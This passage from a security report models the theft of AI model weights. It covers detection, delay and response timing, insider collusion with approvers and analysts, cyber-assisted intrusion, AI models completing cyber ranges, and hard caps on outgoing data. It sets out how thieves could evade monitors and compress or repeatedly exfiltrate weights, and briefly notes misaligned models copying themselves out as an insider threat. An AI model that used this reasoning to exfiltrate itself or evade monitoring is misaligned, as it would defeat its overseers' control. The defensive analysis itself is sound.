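| Detection | All three | 0.4 | 8 hours | 0.75 |
| Response | All three | 0.8 | 48 hours | 0.58 |
| Tasks and detection | Transfer only | 0.4 | 8 hours | 0.40 |
| Tasks, detection and response | Transfer only | 0.4 | 48 hours | 0 |

The defender loses 0.12 from removing the tasks, 0.17 from lowering the detection chance, and 0.52 from both together. The early sensors make up for a weak transfer monitor when they work, but an insider who starts past them leaves the site dependent on that monitor.

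Two of these results are close to a threshold. In the response row, an alarm at the read-access task leaves the thief 48.4 hours of work, less than half an hour more than the response takes. If the response took an hour longer, the probability would fall from 0.58 to 0.30. The zero in the last row would rise to 0.16 if the response time had a 30% spread, because some responses would take less than 44 hours. Lowering the cap to 90 Mbit/s would lengthen the transfer to 49 hours and restore the full 0.40. But an insider who can add 40 hours to a response may be able to add 50, so the site would do better to keep a copy of the logs that the insider can't alter.

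The insider may not need to tamper with anything. The 125 GB version leaves too quickly for an 8-hour response to stop it. If compression takes 12 hours and has a 20% chance of detection, the probability of interruption is 0.20. If the insider can compress the weights somewhere unmonitored, that probability is zero.

The same adjustments apply to the theft of a drive. In the invented route list, an outsider needs 17 minutes, and the chances of detection are 60% on entering the building, 50% on the way to the machine, 80% at the rack and 30% on leaving. With guards 5 minutes away, an alarm at any of the first three points gives them time to interrupt the theft, and the probability of interruption is 0.96. A technician is already allowed to be at the machine, so if a repair order lowers the chance of detection at the rack to 20%, the probability of interruption falls to 0.20. If a guard helps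 by ignoring the alarm for 5 minutes, the probability falls to zero.

### What a second approver restores and collusion removes

The insider in the network example didn't need anyone's permission to read the weights. If every request requires a second person's approval, the row gains a task at the start, which adds almost no delay but has its own chance of detection. Suppose tests show that approvers refuse and report half of the requests made without a good reason. With the 8-hour response, the insider then has to get past both the approver and the transfer monitor, so the probability of interruption rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

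An approver helps even more if the insider can slow the response. A refused insider hasn't started the transfer, so a 48-hour response is quick enough unless the insider gets approval from someone else within those two days. In that case the probability is 0.50 instead of zero.

Requiring a colleague's approval protects much less if nobody reports refusals. An insider who can ask three colleagues in turn, each with an even chance of saying yes, will get approval 87.5% of the time. With an 8-hour response time, the probability of interruption is then about 0.48, barely better than with no approver.

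| Who helps the insider | 8-hour response | 48-hour response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody, and the site requires no second approver | 0.40 | 0 |
| Nobody, and the approver is honest | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The approver | 0.40 | 0 |
| The analyst who receives the transfer alarm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The approver and the analyst | 0 | 0 |

If the insider can choose the approver, one accomplice is enough to cancel the protection. If software picks the approver at random from 20 people, that accomplice comes up only once in 20 requests, and the probability of interruption with an 8-hour response stays at about 0.69. An insider could keep withdrawing the request until the accomplice's name appears, so someone should review withdrawn requests. (An outsider who has stolen the approver's account has the same advantage without persuading anyone.)

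Recruiting an accomplice is itself a task with a chance of detection, since a colleague may report the approach. A site can't easily test how likely that is. Without evidence, the assessor should calculate separate results for the case where the colleague is honest and the case where the colleague colludes, and show both.

### A year of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. He took documents about AI chips, networking and the software that runs AI supercomputers, not model weights. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates his first upload to May 21, 2022 and his last to May 2, 2023, 346 days later.

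It is less certain when Google discovered the uploads. It probably had not done so before December 2023, because Ding still worked there when he downloaded the files to his own computer that month, less than two weeks before leaving. Google must have known by March 2024, when prosecutors first indicted him, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). That puts the lag from the first upload to discovery at roughly 18 to 22 months.

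Someone who went unnoticed for 346 days could send out a 125 GB copy of a model at 361 MB a day, far below the caps in most of the earlier examples. At a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief would go undetected that long only about 3% of the time, compared with 71% at 0.1%. The case fits the lower figure better, but it is weak evidence because Ding may not have uploaded files every day, and documents are much smaller than weights. A single prosecution also can't show how many other insiders a company caught in their first week.

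Prosecutors said that an intern also helped Ding by using his badge to make it look as though he was in the office while he was in China, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. An assessor who relies on door records to place an employee should allow for the possibility that someone else used the badge.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) because he found too little evidence that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret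 theft*).

### Combining a computer intrusion with a physical attack

Sandia's analysts had to account for cyber assistance once computers began to control fences, locks and alarms. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) tested two ways of including cyber assistance in EASI, the route calculation from the previous section.

Gordon and Wyss invented a facility with a fence, a guarded entrance and a vault, where two computer networks controlled some of the sensors and barriers. They varied the fence's chance of detecting an attacker, the delay it caused, the strength of the networks, and the equipment each network controlled. An attacker could ignore the networks, hack either one, or hack both, which made four routes. In one example, the attacker needed 1 minute at the fence, 20 at the entrance and 9 at the vault, and the guards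 needed 30 minutes to respond.

Under the "bounding" method, a successful hack completely disables whatever the network controls. The analyst runs EASI without those sensors and barriers, then allows for the chance that the hack fails:

Chance the defender wins = 1 − (chance the hack succeeds × chance the attacker then gets past what is left)

The analyst does this for each route and takes the lowest result. In the "expected value" method, the analyst assumes the equipment is less effective instead of removing it. If a network resists 75% of hacks, each sensor it controls keeps 75% of its chance of detection, and each barrier keeps 75% of its delay.

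Gordon and Wyss preferred bounding because it includes the purely physical route and shows when an attacker would switch to it. In their tests, hacking helped the attacker only if the network was weak and controlled equipment that would otherwise have hindered the attacker. If the physical sensors were poor, the attacker had little reason to hack. They concluded that a site should balance its physical and cyber security. They chose the inputs arbitrarily, so the results illustrate the methods but don't measure a real site's security.

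Applying the comparison to weights exposes a problem with both methods. Suppose an outsider is stealing the uncompressed weights (2 TB) and the response takes 8 hours. The alarms for read access and for the transfer both pass through one logging system, which resists 75% of hacks. If a hack of that system succeeds, only the first sensor is left, and the probability of interruption is 0.30.

| Method | What it assumes about the hack | Probability of interruption |
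| --- | --- | --- |
| No hack | The thief leaves the logging system alone | 0.92 |
| Bounding | A failed hack ends the attack | 0.83 |
| Expected value | Each affected sensor keeps 75% of its detection chance | 0.80 |
| Separate outcomes | After a failed hack, the thief carries on unnoticed | 0.76 |

The bounding formula counts every failed hack as a win for the defender, which is right only if staff notice the attempt and shut the thief out. Otherwise the thief can still go ahead with the ordinary theft, so the defender's chance of winning is the average of 0.30 and 0.92, weighted by how often the hack works. The expected value method also overstates the defender's chance, because it treats the two sensors as failing independently when one successful hack silences both.

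Bounding also makes it look safer to leave the logging system as it is. Under that formula, a thief would not try to hack a system that resisted more than 88% of hacks. But if a failed hack has no consequences for the thief, trying one is worthwhile however strong the system is. A site can create consequences by making sure that staff investigate failed attempts on its monitoring systems.

Neither method allowed the hack to slow the guards. An assessor who uses them has to add a longer response separately.

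In 2013, MacDonald, Clements and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another American government laboratory, went further with a program called PACRAT (Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool). They describe it in *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*. PACRAT puts the building and the computer network on one map, where an area can be a room or a level of network permission. A path between two areas may have safeguards, each with a delay and a chance of detecting the attacker. Entering one area can change safeguards elsewhere. For example, an attacker who reaches the access-control server can open every lock it manages.

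The program simulates many attacks and lets each attacker find a route, so the analyst doesn't have to think of every route in advance. The attacker moves stealthily until detected, then as fast as possible, and wins by finishing before the response time runs out. To represent an insider, the analyst starts the attacker further inside, which has the same effect as removing tasks.

Thieves stealing weights can also switch from stealth to speed. If they are sending data at a tenth of the cap when the alarm sounds, they may appear to need another 200 hours. But if they learn of the alarm, perhaps from an accomplice on the security team, they can use the whole cap and finish in 20 hours. The assessor should therefore calculate the remaining time at full speed.

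MacDonald and colleagues tried PACRAT on an electrical substation, where the attacker had to open a switch by hand or by computer, and later on a theft in which the attacker had to carry an object out of the site. One site was much more secure than its operators had claimed because its alarm system was separate from its access control. This is a reason for data centers to separate the system that monitors the weights from the one that grants access to them.

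MacDonald and colleagues had much less evidence for their cyber inputs than for their physical ones, because they said cyber safeguards lacked widely available test data. The paper's sample table gives a host firewall, two-factor authentication and network access control the same 25% chance of detection and the same delays, 6 for an attacker in a hurry and 3 for a stealthy one, although a stealthy attacker would normally need longer. The paper labels these values notional. PACRAT simulated only one attacker at a time, so it couldn't represent collusion.

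### AI as an accelerator of intrusion

Tests of AI models now provide some of the missing timings, at least for the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can break into them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

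In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts. By May, a newer version had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain that increase.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

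| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 attempts support, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under those conditions.

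The conditions favored the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. However, better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could make an attack faster than the ones AISI timed.

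An assessor could test the effect of this speed by replacing the 28 hours allotted to the first two tasks in the network example with the duration of the fastest run. For the uncompressed weights, the probability of interruption stays at 0.92, because the 44-hour transfer alone takes longer than the response.

For the 125 GB version, the adjustment cuts the work an intruder has left after the first alarm from 30.8 hours to 8.1. An 8-hour response would arrive with less than 5 minutes to spare. The calculated probability of stopping the theft in time is still 0.30, but a slightly slower response would reduce it to zero. The 0.30 may also be too high if detection depends on analysts who read the logs once a day, because a 5-hour intrusion has only about a one-in-five chance of still being in progress when they look.

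We can infer little from these results about the rest of a weight theft. The models in Zero Energy had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a 16-byte value that can be sent out of any network almost instantly. They didn't have to find terabytes of weights, compress them or send them out under a cap on outbound data.

The range also doesn't provide detection probabilities or response times. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results weren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection would help only if they responded in time, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

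An AI agent with permission to read the weights skips the same two tasks as an employee with that permission, so its timeline needs the same kind of row. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* classifies misaligned models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat. Many of the standard's defenses against states would also apply to these models, but the March 2026 draft contains no measures specific to this threat.

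Times for the early network tasks will go out of date quickly. Haigh expects openly downloadable models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, and thieves can run those without the developer's safeguards. He advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably outdated. A site that used a human test team in 2025 to time attacks on its internal network should repeat the test with a current model, and again when a more capable one appears.

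## Where the comparison with physical protection fails

Sandia's engineers designed their method for fences, vaults and guards. It assumes that someone can measure how long each task takes, that sensors fail independently, that the attack begins when the analyst's timeline does, that the thief gets one try, and that the defender knows where the target is. These assumptions are roughly true of a vault, but any of them can be false for model weights, and some of the errors matter far more than others.

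### Task times

An engineer can find out how long a barrier delays intruders by building a similar one and paying people to break through it. Rivera and colleagues used results from tests of this kind to time a route with seven barriers and 28 tasks. Testers had performed most of the tasks three to five times, but some only once.

| How the analyst combines the tests | Time to get through all seven barriers |
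| --- | --- |
| Add up the average times | 54 minutes |
| Add up half of each average, to allow for a very skilled attacker | 27 minutes |
| Calculate a distribution | Median of 58 minutes, with 95% of attacks taking between 38 minutes and 4 hours |

If the alarm sounds as the attackers start, suppose the guards arrive 35 minutes later. Using the halved times, they arrive 8 minutes after the attackers finish, but using the distribution, the attackers have less than a 2.5% chance of finishing before the guards arrive.

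Even these data have flaws. Testers who attacked the same barrier several times got quicker with practice, and old reports seldom make clear how skilled the testers were. But the data do come from timed tests in which people broke through real barriers.

Software has no comparable measurements of how long attacks take. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of 5,856 data breaches for attack times. Of the 1,795 cases that involved hacking or malware, only five gave an exact time from the break-in to the theft of data, ranging from two days to two months. These times end when the first data leaves, so they don't show how long a large transfer takes. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey, examines a model that uses the attacker's skill and the network's layout to estimate the average time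 to break into a system, and concludes that some of the model's critical inputs "lack validated methods to estimate".

Better tools usually shorten an attack on a wall by minutes. A software barrier can stop most attackers for months but delay one who knows of a hidden flaw by only seconds. According to Kutscher, attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an estimated average of seven days before a fix came out. Even a site that installs every update on the day of release is exposed to those attacks.

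An average hides this difference. Suppose an alarm sounds as the thief reaches the last software barrier, and staff need 8 hours to respond. Half of all thieves know of a flaw and get through in 10 seconds, while the others need 60 days, so the average is 30 days. If the analyst enters that average in EASI with a 30% spread, EASI calculates that the response arrives in time in more than 99% of attacks, when the true figure is 50%. The analyst should calculate the two cases separately and show both results.

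New tools can also make a measured time obsolete. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an AI agent took 9 minutes to complete a set of reverse-engineering challenges (working out how a program works without its source code) that took people 4.8 days. The paper promotes the agent it describes, and a prepared challenge is simpler than a defended network. But even a tenth of that speed-up would cut 4.8 days to an hour and a half.

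The effect on the result depends on how long the transfer takes. In the network example with a 100 Mbit/s cap and an 8-hour response, faster software tasks leave the probability of interruption for the 2 TB file at 0.92, as the calculation with AI attack times showed. For the 125 GB version, entering zero time for both software tasks reduces the probability from 0.30 to zero. Against a capable state, the safe correction is to enter zero for software barriers and count only delays that hardware enforces. To decide which barriers to improve against weaker attackers, the analyst can repeat the calculation with tested times.

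### Independence

A fence sensor and a vault sensor usually fail for different reasons, so analysts multiply the chances that each will miss the intruder. In a data center, one administrator's account may control several sensors. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that attack hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual machines on one server. An intruder who controls the hypervisor can bypass the security software on all of those machines.

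Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of obtaining an account that can silence all three sensors in the network example. The probability of interruption then falls from 0.92 to 0.73. If the sensors were independent, adding a fourth with a 90% chance of detection would raise the probability from 0.92 to 0.99. If the same account controls the fourth sensor, the probability rises only from 0.73 to 0.79, and no number of further sensors under that account can raise it above 0.80. The account may also let the thief remove the cap and lock out the staff who would cut the connection, in which case delay and response would fail along with detection.

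Some Sandia staff have criticized the Design Evaluation Process Outline (DEPO), the design process that the laboratory developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In *Resilience-Based Performance Measures for Next-Generation Systems Security Engineering*, Williams, Adams and colleagues (2021) object that DEPO's calculations treat detection, delay and response as independent, and that analysts often ignore how buildings, computer networks and staff affect one another.

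One proposal is to model a site as a network with separate layers for data, power and people. A simulation of a hypothetical nuclear plant cut random connections one after another and counted the sensor signals that still reached the alarm station. When a junction box lost power, every sensor that reported through it went silent. Over 64 runs, the average number of signals didn't fall in proportion to the number of cuts.

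This is modest evidence against DEPO, because the simulation had no intruder and Williams and colleagues didn't compare its results with a DEPO calculation for the same plant. Rivera and colleagues, who describe the standard calculation, already make an exception for failures with a common cause. An analyst can therefore still use the calculation, but has to look for those causes.

A practical way to find shared weaknesses is to list every account, server, power supply and supplier on which two or more measures depend, then repeat the calculation assuming the thief controls each one in turn. If the result is much worse, the site should split the control. Using different products also helps, though the NIST text in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that variety adds complexity, which can lead to configuration mistakes.

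### Starting point

An analyst can start timing a burglary when the burglar reaches the fence, because until then the burglar has done little except plan. A remote attacker may have finished most of the work months earlier, or let someone else do it. Kutscher reports that criminal groups often break in and pass the access to another group, and that the median time from break-in to handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

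If the intruder got past the first two sensors before the site began monitoring, only the transfer remains, as it does for an insider with read access. The probability of interruption is then 0.80 for the 2 TB file and zero for the 125 GB version. The site can count the earlier chances of detection only if those sensors were working when the intruder passed them. For example, a monitor installed in June could not have detected an entry in March.

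The analyst should therefore add a row in which the intruder already holds an administrator's account. The site can also search for hidden intruders. If each monthly search has a 20% chance of finding one, an intruder who waits four months has a 59% chance of being caught before the transfer starts. This assumes that the searches are independent. If they all skip the routers and other network devices where intruders install backdoors such as BRICKSTORM, more searches won't find those backdoors.

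### Repetition

Guards who interrupt a burglar can usually make an arrest, but a remote attacker who loses a connection can come back. The attacker may not even need to break in again, since Kutscher says some backdoors routinely survive reboots and standard clean-up. The attacker has also practiced on the real system and may be faster the next time, just as Sandia's testers got quicker with each trial.

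The probability of interruption covers one attempt. If it is 0.92, a site has only about a 43% chance of stopping ten attempts in a row. To stop all ten with 95% probability, it would have to stop each one with a probability of 99.5%. These figures assume that neither side learns from failed attempts. A site that finds and fixes the weakness used in each attempt will do better.

The attacker also keeps any data copied out before staff cut the connection. Suppose the alarm sounds as soon as each transfer of the 2 TB file begins, and staff always take 8 hours to cut the connection. At 100 Mbit/s, the attacker gets 360 GB out each time.

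| Attempt | Already copied | Time needed for the rest | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | 44 hours | Staff cut the connection after 8 hours |
| 2 | 360 GB | 36 hours | Staff cut the connection after 8 hours |
| 3 | 720 GB | 28 hours | Staff cut the connection after 8 hours |
| 4 | 1,080 GB | 20 hours | Staff cut the connection after 8 hours |
| 5 | 1,440 GB | 12 hours | Staff cut the connection after 8 hours |
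| 6 | 1,800 GB | 4.4 hours | The theft is complete |

An analyst who restarts the calculation for each attempt will count the first five as successful defenses. Subtracting the data already stolen before calculating the time left corrects this error. After the fifth attempt, the site would have to lower its transfer cap below 56 Mbit/s or respond in less than 4.4 hours.

Game theorists have modeled such contests with a game called FlipIt, in which two players compete for a computer and either can spend resources to seize it without knowing who holds it at the time. Farhang and Grossklags add the times needed to break in, to notice and to react, and calculate when the defender should reset the system. A site could use such a model to decide how often to rebuild its servers, but a rebuild would not recover the 360 GB of stolen weights. FlipLeakage, an earlier game by the same pair, is closer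 to weight theft because it allows for information that leaks at a rate that depends on the quality of the defense.

Nuclear plant operators can sometimes still cool the reactor after sabotage, according to *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022). Across four simulated attack scenarios, portable emergency equipment reduced the total probability of core damage from 0.63 to 0.26. An analyst of weight theft can't allow for a similar recovery, because staff can't get the copy back once it has been stolen.

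### Location

An analyst assessing a vault starts at the target and works outwards through the layers around it. When the alarm sounds, the guards know where to go. A remote attacker, however, may be active on several machines at two sites, so staff who isolate one machine may leave the others sending data.

An unknown copy of the weights does more damage, because it is missing from the route list and may have no sensors. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the thief finds such a copy and takes it unnoticed, a calculated 0.92 is really about 0.82, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

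A site can estimate how many copies it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 copies and the other finds 36, with 32 found by both. The estimated total is 40 × 36 ÷ 32, or 45. Together the teams have found 44, so they have probably missed about one. The true number may well be higher, because a copy that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

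### Timing the attack or relying on hard limits

Despite these problems, an analyst can still defend the method as a way to compare designs, because that requires less accurate estimates than predicting an outcome. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes "compromise graphs", which give each step of an attack an estimated time. Engineers use them to compare network layouts by how long the fastest attack on each would take. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the layouts still rank in the same order.

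Some conclusions don't depend on software times. The earlier finding that a better transfer monitor wouldn't help against the 125 GB theft rests only on the file size, the cap and the response time, all of which the site can measure. By the same numbers, the monitor would help only if the site responded more than 5.2 hours sooner or lowered the cap below 35 Mbit/s.

Other comparisons are fragile. The table shows the probability of interruption for the 125 GB theft after the site doubles one detection chance.

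| Time the thief needs to gain read access | Double the first sensor's chance | Double the read-access sensor's chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 8 hours | 0.76 | 0.86 |

A 4-hour difference in a number that nobody can measure reliably changes which sensor the site should improve. An analyst should recommend a purchase only if it remains the better choice across that number's whole plausible range.

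There is a strong case that defenses against states should not depend on detection at all. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. No site has a tested detection probability for such an attacker, and Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that commercial test teams can't replicate the techniques of advanced state operations. Any probability of interruption against a state is therefore mostly guesswork, but a hardware cap on outgoing data limits even an attacker who has evaded every sensor.

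A hard cap also depends on assumptions. Suppose a developer sets a cap of 2.7 GB a day so that stealing the 2 TB file would take two years.

| Assumption | What might go wrong | Time the theft takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | The thief compresses the weights to 125 GB | 46 days |
| Coverage | A 10 Gbit/s link has no cap | 27 minutes for all 2 TB |
| Duration | The weights are still worth stealing after two years | Two years, which is now too short |

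The SL5 draft acknowledges that its cap depends on an assumption about size, and it lets each organization decide what counts as "acceptable time scales". A state willing to spend years on an operation might simply wait. Without detection, the developer would never learn that one of the assumptions had failed. The draft therefore retains monitoring and incident response as additional layers, and response time matters again once the cap fails.

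Supporters of hard limits can answer that these assumptions are easier to check. Engineers can trace cables and measure files, but they can't inspect a foreign government's collection of unknown flaws. They can also add a margin. A cap of about 34 MB a day, enough for almost 6 million words, would protect even the 125 GB version for ten years. Size remains the weakest assumption, because better compression would shorten the theft again.

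This answer is convincing for a research group that can work within 34 MB a day. The group should rely on the cap against states and use timing analysis to examine any link or exception outside it. A popular chatbot has to send out thousands of times as much data, so its developer still has to detect and stop the thief in time. Timing analysis can guide that developer's spending, but the developer shouldn't present the resulting probability as its chance of stopping a state.

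Better tests would help with both approaches. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. These exercises could provide realistic times for software tasks and might uncover links without a cap. But at that rate, a site would need more than seven years to record the 29 straight detections that would support a claim that it detects 90% of attacks.
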